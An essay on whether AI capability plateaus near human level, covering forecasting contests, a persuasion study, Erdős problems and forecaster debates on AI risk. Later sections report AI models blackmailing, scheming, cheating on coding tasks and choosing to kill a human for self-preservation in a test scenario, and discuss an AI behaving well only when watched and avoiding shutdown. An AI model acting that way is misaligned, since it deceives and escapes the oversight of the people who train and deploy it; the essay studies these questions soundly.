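Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they think people are already close to the limit of possible performance on many real-world mental tasks. They think this because much of the error on those tasks is irreducible, meaning that the outcome is partly random and even the best performer will often get it wrong. In their view, few real-world mental tasks are like chess, where human limitations, notably speed, are so severe that a player with a chess program can hardly do better than play whatever move it suggests.

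They name two such tasks. They predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

The condition about self-interest excludes most persuasion experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise an earlier safety evaluation in which some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others were asked to give up a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity willingly, so neither test shows whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. They also admit that their predictions are imprecise, because they are unsure how much allowance to make for minor human failings, such as limited patience in persuasion or poor *calibration*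 in forecasting. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events she calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time.

The essay also claims, more broadly, that AI is not more intelligent in any useful sense than people acting with the help of AI. AI could hardly outperform such people, because a person with access to a better forecaster can copy its answers. The two predictions are easier to test because they compare AI with people who have only simple tools.

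### The reply from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Its members agree that some error is irreducible, but see no reason why the limit should be at the human level. They also deny that there is a single human level. The best performer in a village of 100 people will usually lose to the best in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world. People keep declaring that some genius has reached the limit, until a greater one comes along. Better tools and methods raise performance further. They compare concluding that the current leader has reached the limit to learning that the fastest human runs 25 miles an hour and deciding that this must be the speed of light.

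The AI Futures Project applies this argument to the history of forecasting. In the mid-1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to measure how well people predict political events, and he eventually identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did much better than others. Around 2015, the forecasting platform Metaculus developed ways of weighting many people's forecasts that beat most individuals. Someone looking for the upper limit would have named professional pundits in 1980, single superforecasters in 2010, and teams of superforecasters in 2020. Evolution gives no reason to expect a limit here either, because natural selection did not reward people for scoring well in forecasting contests. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting is a favorable example and that the remaining room for improvement may be small.

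This is a good answer to anyone who puts the limit at the human level without giving a reason, but a weaker one to the claim that people have reached the limit because it is low. Almost any adult can learn never to lose at noughts and crosses, and no machine can do better. Evolution didn't select for that skill, yet it is no coincidence that people and machines are equally good at it. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasting is similar because, once a careful person has used the available information, the rest is mostly chance.

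Their definition of human ability includes tools and teamwork, so they can regard the progress from pundits to Metaculus as human forecasting getting better. This answers part of the argument about tools. But each of those advances revealed room for improvement that few people had noticed before, which makes it harder to be confident that none is left now.

### Learning from less data

The two sides disagree in much the same way about how quickly AI can learn. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades. Developers could not safely let cars that drove badly practise on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever AI has to learn from experiments on people or organisations, such as trials of drugs or economic policies.

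The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours. Any limit on how fast something can learn to drive is therefore far less strict than the record of self-driving cars suggests. An AI that learned as much from each mile as a teenager does would not need two decades, and the AI Futures Project sees no reason why AI could not learn even more efficiently.

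This comparison leaves out the teenager's advantage of sixteen years spent seeing and moving, but an AI could also learn a lot about the world before its first driving lesson. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a more relevant objection in their essay, warning that there may be no single breakthrough that makes AI learn efficiently at everything. Language models already learn some tasks, but not all, from a few examples in the prompt. This is a reason to expect slow and uneven progress, but it doesn't suggest that progress will end at the human level.

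Chance variation in experiments limits what any learner, human or machine, can conclude from them. Suppose a drug trial has 100 patients in each of two groups, and about half of each group recovers. Chance alone gives the difference between the groups' recovery rates a standard error of about 7 percentage points, however clever the person or machine that analyses the data. A better learner might design a better trial or make more use of earlier findings, and so need fewer patients, but it would still need some.

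### How much room is left above the best forecasters

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the *Brier score*. For a yes-or-no question, this is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose that an event has a probability p, given everything that anyone could have found out in advance, and that a forecaster gives it a probability q. Her expected score is

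p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right is the irreducible error, which is the same for every forecaster. The second is the forecaster's own error. If p is 80%, the irreducible error is 0.16. A forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of 0.17. Although that is well above 0, even a perfect forecaster would beat her by only 0.01 on average.

Nobody can observe p directly, and good calibration doesn't reveal it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of a large set of events an 80% chance, and 80% of them happen. Suppose also that she overlooked a source of information that would have divided these events into two equal groups, one with a 98% chance of happening and the other with a 62% chance. A rival who used that source would expect an average score of about 0.128, compared with her 0.16. About a fifth of the error that looked irreducible therefore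 came from information she had overlooked. Narayanan and Kapoor's first prediction thus depends on there being little useful information about elections and wars that AI could find or interpret but trained people could not.

One way to test whether human forecasters have reached the limit of accuracy is to average their forecasts with an AI's. If a human says 70% and an AI says 90%, and the true chance is 80%, each forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.17, while their average has a score of 0.16 (lower is better). If such averages regularly beat the best humans, the humans can't have been at the limit. If they don't, the humans may still be below it, because the AI may have missed the same information.

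Another way is to look at how far ahead people can predict events. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. The ordinary forecasters' performance was therefore far from the limit. Meteorologists can explain from the chaotic motion of the atmosphere why weather forecasts become no better than chance about 15 days out, but there is no comparable theory for elections. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on what might come after human-level AI, lists as an open question when it is possible to predict what such systems will be unable to do.

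Differences in Brier scores can be tiny. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims that AI matches the best forecasters, describes a test on 177 Metaculus questions in which a language model scored 0.0934 and a human crowd 0.0952. The model's developers had first applied a formula that corrects for systematic overconfidence or underconfidence. Without it, the model scored 0.0999, which was worse than the crowd. They did not correct the crowd's forecasts in the same way, so the model's lead may have been due entirely to calibration. Poor calibration is one of the human failings that Narayanan and Kapoor were unsure how much to allow for.

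The questions in that test had also been resolved before the model answered them. Researchers who test forecasters on past events try to hide everything published afterwards, but some of it often leaks through. An informal attempt to repeat the test's result on other questions failed. Contests to forecast events that haven't happened yet are much better evidence.

### Would progress stop or slow down at the human level?

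Google DeepMind's 2025 plan for AI safety assumes "no human ceiling", meaning that AI's capabilities will keep advancing after they match those of the most capable humans. The company's researchers argue that AI is already superhuman at several tasks, such as Go, and is becoming more general, so people should expect superhuman performance at more tasks. They also claim that nobody has given a principled reason why AI should stop improving once it matches the best people.

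The last claim puts the burden of proof on anyone who believes in a ceiling. Irreducible error is a principled reason to believe in one, but only on some tasks, so the claim can't settle the dispute over forecasting. The trend towards general systems doesn't settle it either. It shows that one model can now do many kinds of work, but not that it can do each kind better than people. But Google DeepMind's assumption is about AI's capabilities overall, and Narayanan and Kapoor also expect those to keep increasing. People making safety plans only need to think the assumption is likely enough to prepare for.

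*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) makes the stronger claim that once AI reaches human level at a task, it often becomes much better than any human almost immediately. Go fits this description. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, and by the following year AlphaGo Zero was far stronger than the version that beat him. Chess fits only if "human level" means the level of the world champion. A chess program first played in human tournaments in 1967, at the level of a fairly weak club player, and no program beat the reigning world champion in a match until thirty years later.

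Those thirty years are surprising if human brains are nearly identical machines, because AI should then progress from the level of the weakest players to that of the strongest very quickly. In 2019 Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting, offered two explanations for why people's abilities differ so much. One is that a small fault can make a complex machine work much worse. If harmful mutations cause many such faults, people with very similar brains could differ greatly in how well they learn. The other is that people learn about equally well but practise for very different amounts of time.

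These explanations have different implications for the AI Futures Project's argument from human geniuses. If faults explain most of the variation, the best people are those with the fewest faults, and they may be close to the best a human brain can do. We would still know little about what a differently built machine could do. If practice explains most of it, the best people are limited by the length of a human life. Someone who played ten games of Go a day for 40 years would play 146,000, while AlphaGo Zero played nearly 5 million in three days. On either explanation, the existence of geniuses shows that ordinary people are below the limit of a task, but not how far below it the geniuses are.

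AI progress might also slow near the human level because people write the text that models learn from, set the tasks and grade many of the answers. Learning from human writing doesn't by itself prevent a model from surpassing any one writer, partly because, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, the model learns from almost all written text rather than from a single person. But once a model is better than the best people, developers will find it harder to obtain examples it can learn from, set tasks it can't already do, and tell whether a new answer is an improvement. Progress could therefore slow even on a task where performance far above the human level is possible, though it might speed up again if developers found another source of feedback.

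Forecasting can help to show whether bots stop improving at the human level because they lack good human teachers or because the remaining error is irreducible. Developers can grade a bot's forecasts against what happened, without a human expert. They can also give it only the data that existed on some past date, test its forecasts of what happened next, then change its instructions, wipe its memory and try again. Humans can't practise this way. If bots match the best human forecasters and then stop improving for years, a lack of good human teachers would be a poor explanation.

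### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of AI persuasion against human experts. In three of the four experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it in typed messages with a human or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The main conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

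The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to competitive debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many returned for a second round after practising against the AI that had beaten them. They could reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have written at any point. The table shows how far each group moved people's agreement compared with the control group.

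| Persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI was more persuasive on average than every human group, and it did better on all ten topics. No individual debater or member of the public had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

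The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested a version of the AI that wrote messages about as long as the debaters' and waited about as long before sending them. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6, which is narrow enough to show that the two were about equally persuasive. The AI also made fewer checkable factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of about 37. Across the groups of humans and AIs, those that made more claims were more persuasive, and the accuracy of the claims seemed to matter little.

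These results count against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas, since it mattered a great deal in typed persuasion. The debaters were clearly not at the limit of what a persuader can achieve in 14 minutes. But they were as persuasive as the AI when both wrote at the same pace, so there is no sign here that the AI had found arguments beyond human reach. Comparisons of argument quality should therefore adjust for typing speed, but comparisons of what AI can do in practice shouldn't, because people using the AI won't slow it down.

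Neither result tests the prediction itself, because people can change a survey answer without giving anything up. The fourth experiment came closer to testing it. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

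That is a large difference in behaviour, and the money was real. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already ruled out this kind of test, and the sum here was much smaller than the £20 in the evaluation they criticised. Someone who gives 50 pence to a children's charity may be doing what they want with the money. The canvassers also had to type, so they couldn't use their faces or voices as they normally would on a doorstep.

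The effects on opinion mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on willingness to donate.

A fair test of the prediction would need people who stand to lose something they care about. For example, skilled human negotiators and an AI could each try to talk participants into a deal they have good reason to refuse, with enough money at stake to hurt. Ethics committees would limit the stakes, so experiments may never test the most dangerous cases. The existing results should still lower confidence in the prediction, because they show that human experts had room for improvement at a closely related task. But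 people may resist much harder when they can see that they will lose by agreeing. If so, being better at changing survey answers would help little.

### The Metaculus Cup

Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI Futures Project's reply, calls forecasting "a great test case". In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in July 2026, he says he has thought about this prediction longer than any other in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay without finding a decisive refutation. If AI reaches the level of the best forecasters and then levels off, he writes, there may be something special about the human level after all. If it keeps improving, people should expect the same with other skills.

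AI forecasters usually consist of a language model and a harness that guides it through lengthy research. Several compete against people in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with about fifty questions. In the spring of 2026, humans took the first two places and a bot came third. Metaculus users then gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer contest, but one won it on 5 September. Other bots came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth, according to the Hindustan Times. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had worked on it for less than 150 hours and spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data.

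*AI is not normal technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, treats their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as falsified or soon to be, but the Cup result doesn't justify that. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about geopolitical events and teams of trained humans. The Cup also had questions about the price of oil and the spread of a virus, and its human entrants competed as individuals and were not necessarily the best in the world. With about fifty questions, luck has a large effect on who comes first. Some human forecasters now use AI for their research, so the contest doesn't cleanly separate people from machines.

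Metaculus also runs a contest that is closer to the prediction, with a team of professional forecasters on one side and a team of bots on the other. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would pass its professionals by the middle of 2027. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported in December that ten professionals had beaten a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, which was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The bots' scores against the professionals since 2024, where zero would be a tie, are as follows:

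| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The bots have almost certainly improved a great deal since early 2025. The latest result is imprecise, though. A p-value of 0.935 for a difference of 0.26 implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the data are compatible with either team being about 6 points better. The result also depends on choosing good bots, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. Four of the ten professionals individually did better than every bot.

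Narayanan and Kapoor's first prediction has held so far, but most people on the other side also expected this result at this stage, because bots have to draw level with the best humans before passing them. The two views differ about the next few years. Alexander expected to have a good idea of the answer by the summer of 2027, and a decisive answer a year later. If the bots' score is still near zero by then, despite better models and all the practice on past events, the case for irreducible error will be much stronger than it is now.

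In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, though he works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts. Forecasts several years ahead, which governments often need, remain largely untested because good AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough.

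### Problems that nobody had solved

Mathematics is a useful comparison because it has no irreducible error of this kind. A proof is either correct or not, regardless of chance. If AI levelled off near the best human mathematicians, something else would have to explain it.

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left hundreds of unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test based on 68 of them, all open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked the ones he thought most significant and difficult from about 650 unsolved ones. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. It gets one try at each, and must stop after 72 hours of work or $300 of spending.

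OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two of Anthropic's Claude models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and Astra solved three more. The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Astra solved one problem in all six of its attempts and another in all four, while 172 attempts at problems outside the five all failed. Running more copies of the same model would therefore probably have added little, at least at these budgets.

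Astra solved problems that no mathematician had yet solved, but this doesn't show that it is a better mathematician than people are. Bloom chose only unsolved problems, so the human score was zero by design and any success would put AI ahead. ARC-AGI-2 had the opposite bias, because its puzzles were chosen to defeat AI. A fairer comparison would give mathematicians the same problems and the same budget, and $300 would pay for very little of an expert's time.

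The test is also harder than ordinary mathematics because it requires proofs in Lean. When an OpenAI model resolved another of Erdős's problems, its proof was 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical language, but the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines. Astra may have found ideas that would have convinced a mathematician but that it couldn't turn into checked code before the money ran out.

The count rose quickly after the first run. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) had listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. The list includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so the count isn't a score for any model. But many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 AI-generated proofs in October. OpenAI has not said how many problems its model attempted or how much it spent on them, so the release doesn't show how often AI can go beyond what mathematicians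 have done.

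## How the default enters arguments about AI risk

Two people can agree that AI will soon prove theorems that no mathematician could and still disagree about whether it will cause a catastrophe. Optimists and pessimists both presume in some arguments that AI will resemble people and in others that it won't.

The economist Robin Hanson argues for optimism from similarity, a view that the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarised in the *Alignment Newsletter* before today's chatbots existed. Other optimists argue from the peculiar way that developers train neural networks. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (Ruthenis, 2023) sets out their case and disputes what they infer from it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a long debate that included pessimists who compare AI with the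 human species. The AI Futures Project argues for pessimism from difference.

| | Argues from similarity | Argues from difference |
|---|---|---|
| **Optimists** | Hanson, in Rohin Shah's summary: people lose only a limited amount when they employ agents cleverer than themselves | The optimists Ruthenis describes: training reaches inside a network and would remove any machinery for deceit |
| **Pessimists** | The "concerned" group in Rosenberg and colleagues: more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones extinct | AI Futures Project: AI will improve itself far beyond the human level |

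Wei Dai's fear that AI will gain technical skill long before good philosophical judgement is another pessimistic argument from difference. Optimists, like pessimists, argue from both similarity and difference. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* lists positions that each imply low risk. One is that intelligence has a ceiling around the human level, which would make AI like us. Another is that off-switches will always work, which would give us a control over AI that we don't have over each other.

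### Four arguments with the default reversed

Hanson's argument has three premises:

1. People often employ agents who know more than they do and have different interests, as clients do when they hire lawyers.
2. The employers' losses are limited, even when the agent is cleverer.
3. AI will be an agent of this kind.

He concludes that losses from clever AI will be limited too. The third premise is the presumption of similarity. If AI is much further above us in ability than any lawyer is above a client, the record of lawyers and clients is a poor guide, and the argument fails. If AI is less able than a lawyer, it may do less harm, and the conclusion could still hold for a different reason. Shah disputes the second premise. He finds it very hard to believe that losses stay limited when the agent is perfectly rational, and says that he and others looked for research showing that they do and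 found little.

To trick its developers, a network would need internal machinery that works out what they want and plans around it. On the argument from training, this machinery wouldn't last, because training changes the weights that affect an answer and a network could do what the developers want more simply without it. Training would therefore replace it with something more direct. Managers can't do this to their employees, because they can reward people but can't rewire their brains.

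Even if an AI can deceive as well as a person can, its developers can still read and change its weights, because that depends on how computers work and not on how able the AI is. But the AI could behave well only when watched, as some employees do. It would then earn the same rewards as an honest AI, and the training algorithm would have nothing to correct. The developers could not be sure that training had made it honest.

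The argument from species also has three premises:

1. Many large animals became extinct after humans reached their continents.
2. Humans could do this because they were more intelligent.
3. An AI far more capable than humans would use its abilities much as humans used theirs.

This argument mixes the two defaults, since it assumes that AI will surpass us in ability but use that ability as we do. An AI with no need for food or land might have no reason to displace anyone, so the history of mammoths would be weak evidence about how it would behave. Pessimists then need a different third premise, usually *instrumental convergence*, the hypothesis that acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown are useful for achieving almost any goal. The conclusion can still hold with that premise, but it is then based on a theory about goals instead of the fossil record.

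The AI Futures Project expects AI to enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years, and eventually to do things that Narayanan and Kapoor think it cannot. For this to happen, AI must become good enough at AI research to speed it up, and the gains must not run out near the human level. Predicting a catastrophe also requires assuming that people will still be relying on safeguards built for weaker systems.

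If AI levels off near the best humans, the loop ends early and the argument loses its most alarming step, but a weaker argument for pessimism survives. A reader of Ruthenis's post suggests that we might still get cheap systems exactly as smart as people but a hundred times faster. He thinks they would be extremely useful if their goals were right, and that even systems only at the human level would probably pose substantial dangers if their goals were wrong.

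### The charge that the premise can't lose

AgentMa (2026), in *But AI is Different*, an essay posted in May, claims that arguments for AI catastrophe all depend on the premise of difference, and that believers protect this premise from all evidence. AgentMa gives three cases in which someone offers a reassuring precedent and a pessimist dismisses it:

- People have controlled coerced populations for millennia. But those populations had human goals and limited power.
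- Humans and chimpanzees don't single-mindedly pursue one objective. But a sufficiently intelligent system would find ways to do so that we can't foresee.
- Present systems don't improve themselves without limit, because they need more chips. But a smarter system would find a way around the shortage.

AgentMa calls the premise "self-sealing". Superintelligence doesn't exist, so no past case belongs to its reference class. A believer can suppose that enough intelligence overcomes any obstacle, and that the future system will differ from any precedent in whatever way supports the argument. AgentMa concludes that this premise, rather than any fact, explains why well-informed people estimate the risk at anywhere from 1% to 50%.

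AgentMa also argues that this sort of reasoning has a bad record. Historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even with the archives open to them. If people can't agree on the causes of past events, AgentMa says, they should expect to do worse at deducing the effects of a machine nobody has built. AgentMa quotes Dwarkesh Patel on the factions of the Russian Revolution, who argued fiercely about the working class and the laws of history. None of them anticipated what Patel thinks mattered most for economic development, such as entrepreneurs and voluntary exchange.

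The charge is fair against anyone who answers every obstacle with "a superintelligence would find a way". It is less fair against the AI Futures Project, which dates its predictions. If ten years pass without a self-improvement loop, its forecast will have been wrong. AgentMa's third case can also be tested, because AI companies can measure what share of their research their models do.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares, but it also lists their evidence: Claude Opus 4 blackmailed and schemed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, and several models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves in a hypothetical scenario written by Anthropic. If such behaviour makes the premise more likely, its disappearance from later, more capable models should make the premise less likely. A critic can reasonably ask Yudkowsky and Soares to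 say in advance by how much.

Vivek S, replying to AgentMa, argues that conceptual reasoning is the best method available for some questions. He says the history of earlier technologies is a good guide to how quickly businesses will adopt AI but a poor guide to whether AI will automate all human mental work. Electricity and television didn't automate it, but nobody could have explained how they would, whereas it is fairly clear how AI might. He sees no good alternative to conceptual thinking about whether powerful AI will leave humanity without control, though he accepts that such thinking can mislead people in either direction. *AI is not normal technology* adds that a technology can have gradual effects and still be unlike its predecessors.

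An account that identifies itself as an AI agent called Luci commented under the original posting of *But AI is Different* that the objection applies equally to the other default. Comparing AI with coerced populations is also a choice of reference class, and no observation of superintelligence supports it. That is correct, and it leaves AgentMa with a case for uncertainty instead of a case for low risk. The account also claims that uncertainty calls for caution when the stakes are unequal, but that depends on what being cautious would mean giving up.

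### Whether present systems tell us about later ones

Ruthenis defends a version of the premise that AgentMa attacks. He wrote in December 2023, when studies of language models were leading some researchers to think AI was safer than older theoretical arguments implied. Those arguments concern systems that plan and understand the world as people do, but with far more power and different values. The only known examples of human-like planning are humans and some human groups. He thought language models did not secretly plot, so findings about them revealed little about systems that would.

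He therefore presumes that language models differ from people and that truly general AI will resemble people. He places the burden of proof on anyone who claims that the methods used for language models will lead to general AI. He also thinks that the models' safety and their limitations have the same source, so removing the limitations would also remove the safety. He worries most that a developer will correctly conclude that today's models are harmless, later change the design to make them more capable, and forget that the conclusion applied only to the old design.

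One critic replied that a language model might do all its serious planning in writing, because a single pass through the network is too short for such planning. Such a system could be powerful enough to take over human research, yet people could read its plans if the written reasoning was honest and contained no hidden code. The critic thought there was about a 15% chance that AI able to automate research would work this way, and another reader thought the chance was much higher. The critic also thought that careful experiments on deliberately flawed models could teach researchers a lot about later ones. Ruthenis conceded that his title was perhaps not the most accurate, but he maintained the narrower claim that we have little evidence for assuming that general AI will share the limitations of present models.

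The narrower claim is sound, but his confidence in the safety of language models now looks misplaced. He expected them to remain basically safe even at a thousand times their size, and to make no stellar scientific discoveries. Models have since schemed in tests and proved theorems that no mathematician had proved. He could answer that reinforcement learning and long written reasoning are the sort of design change he warned about. If so, his argument is no longer a reason to ignore current systems, because they have begun to show the behaviour he said was missing.

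How much we can learn about later AI systems from present ones depends on what they have in common. Experiments on whether today's written reasoning is honest are good evidence about future models if those models also reason in writing, but much weaker evidence if developers switch to models that reason internally.

### Eight weeks of argument

AgentMa's claim about why estimates of risk differ so much is partly testable. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute did not materially change the forecasts of either specialists or superforecasters. Some people suspected that the two sides had not fully understood each other, so the institute ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would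 change their minds. It took place in April and May 2023, and the report followed in March 2024.

Eleven of the 22 participants were "sceptics", nine superforecasters and two subject experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were safety researchers and others who knew a lot about AI. The institute found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Over eight weeks, the sceptics worked for a median of 80 hours and the concerned group for 31. Both groups read, wrote forecasts, debated online and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views.

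The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

| Median estimate | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 0.10% | 25% |
| After the debate | 0.12% | 20% |

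Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI after GPT-4's release, so even this small convergence had little to do with the other side's arguments. Both groups could summarise their opponents' reasoning well.

The participants and organisers also came up with about 250 ideas for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change people's estimates. The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two pseudonymous participants, Blake, a sceptic who put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, a member of the concerned group who put it at 22.9%. If METR found these abilities, Yael's estimate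 would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would hardly change, so their disagreement would grow. If METR did not, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4%. On average, the institute expected the answer to reduce the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%.

Results about ability would have narrowed the disagreement even less. By the institute's measure, learning whether AI could solve new mathematical problems would, on average, have moved the typical pair slightly further apart. If most experts had accepted a theoretical solution to the problem of controlling AI, the median concerned estimate would have fallen from 25% to 2%, while the sceptics' would have stayed the same. The concerned group gave weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in the real world.

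The groups were surprisingly close on whether AI would become very able. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Rosenberg and colleagues trace the disagreement about risk to four longer-term expectations:

- how long AI will take to go far beyond humans in every relevant field
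- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction
- whether killing every human will remain difficult even for very advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450. But the groups gave similar chances of at least one severe outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or very low human well-being. The medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

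Part of the gap also comes from the choice of outcome. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the institute's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), wrote that he thinks human extinction is perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome from AI in general. But a gap remained when the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, with medians of 1% and 32%.

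Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published in September 2025, checks some of the forecasts from the 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants. It reports that both specialists and superforecasters had underestimated AI. On four tests of AI progress, specialists had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

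Across all 38 questions settled by then, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and a person's accuracy did not correlate significantly with their estimate of long-term risk. The results therefore do not show that the pessimists were right about risk too. Sceptics have reason to expect faster progress than they did, but both groups already expected very able AI by 2100, so this need not change the sceptics' view of the danger very much.

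### How much the default on ability can explain

The two groups gave nearly the same answer on whether AI will match people at most mental work, so that question explains almost none of this gap. Their views on whether AI will go far beyond people, and how soon, could explain much more. The sceptics' figure of 2450 is hard to interpret because they may have expected AI to stay near the human level for centuries, or society to keep control of much more capable systems. The institute listed this as an open question.

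A rough calculation shows that no single disagreement has to be large to explain the gap between the two groups. An estimate of 20% is about 167 times as high as 0.12%. Suppose a catastrophe requires bad luck on all four of the institute's long-term expectations, and that the groups differ by the same factor on each. That factor would be only about 3.6, since 3.6 to the fourth power is about 168. Two of the four, the time needed to surpass humans and the difficulty of killing everyone, are largely about ability. If the sceptics adopted the concerned group's view of both, their estimate would rise from 0.12% to about 1.5%, still less than a tenth of 20%. The equal factors are invented, but they illustrate how people could settle the whole dispute about ability and still disagree widely about the risk.

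Views on an AI's goals matter at least as much as views on its abilities. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* cites a British poll of people who put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. Of these, 34% said AI wouldn't be able to defeat humanity and 35% said it wouldn't want to. A larger share, 61%, expected something else to destroy civilisation first. An AI's abilities don't determine its goals, so someone could accept every pessimistic claim about ability and still think AI wouldn't want to defeat humanity.

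A person's estimate of AI risk can depend heavily on how fast they expect AI to improve, even if their view of how able it will eventually become stays the same. At the time of his interview, Shah thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would cause no existential catastrophe, even without extra effort from people focused on the long-term future. He expected gradual progress, with warning signs that researchers would act on. If progress came in a sudden jump instead, he put the chance of doom at 70%, though he said he was very unsure.

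Some arguments about risk hardly involve ability. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher whom Shah also summarised, started from the idea that few things can each reduce the value of the future by 10%, or there would be no value left. He then listed several ways to avoid disaster, any one of which would be enough, and estimated a loss of about 10%. Readers noticed that his starting point is weaker than it sounds, because ten independent dangers that each destroy a tenth of what remains would still leave about 35% of the original value.

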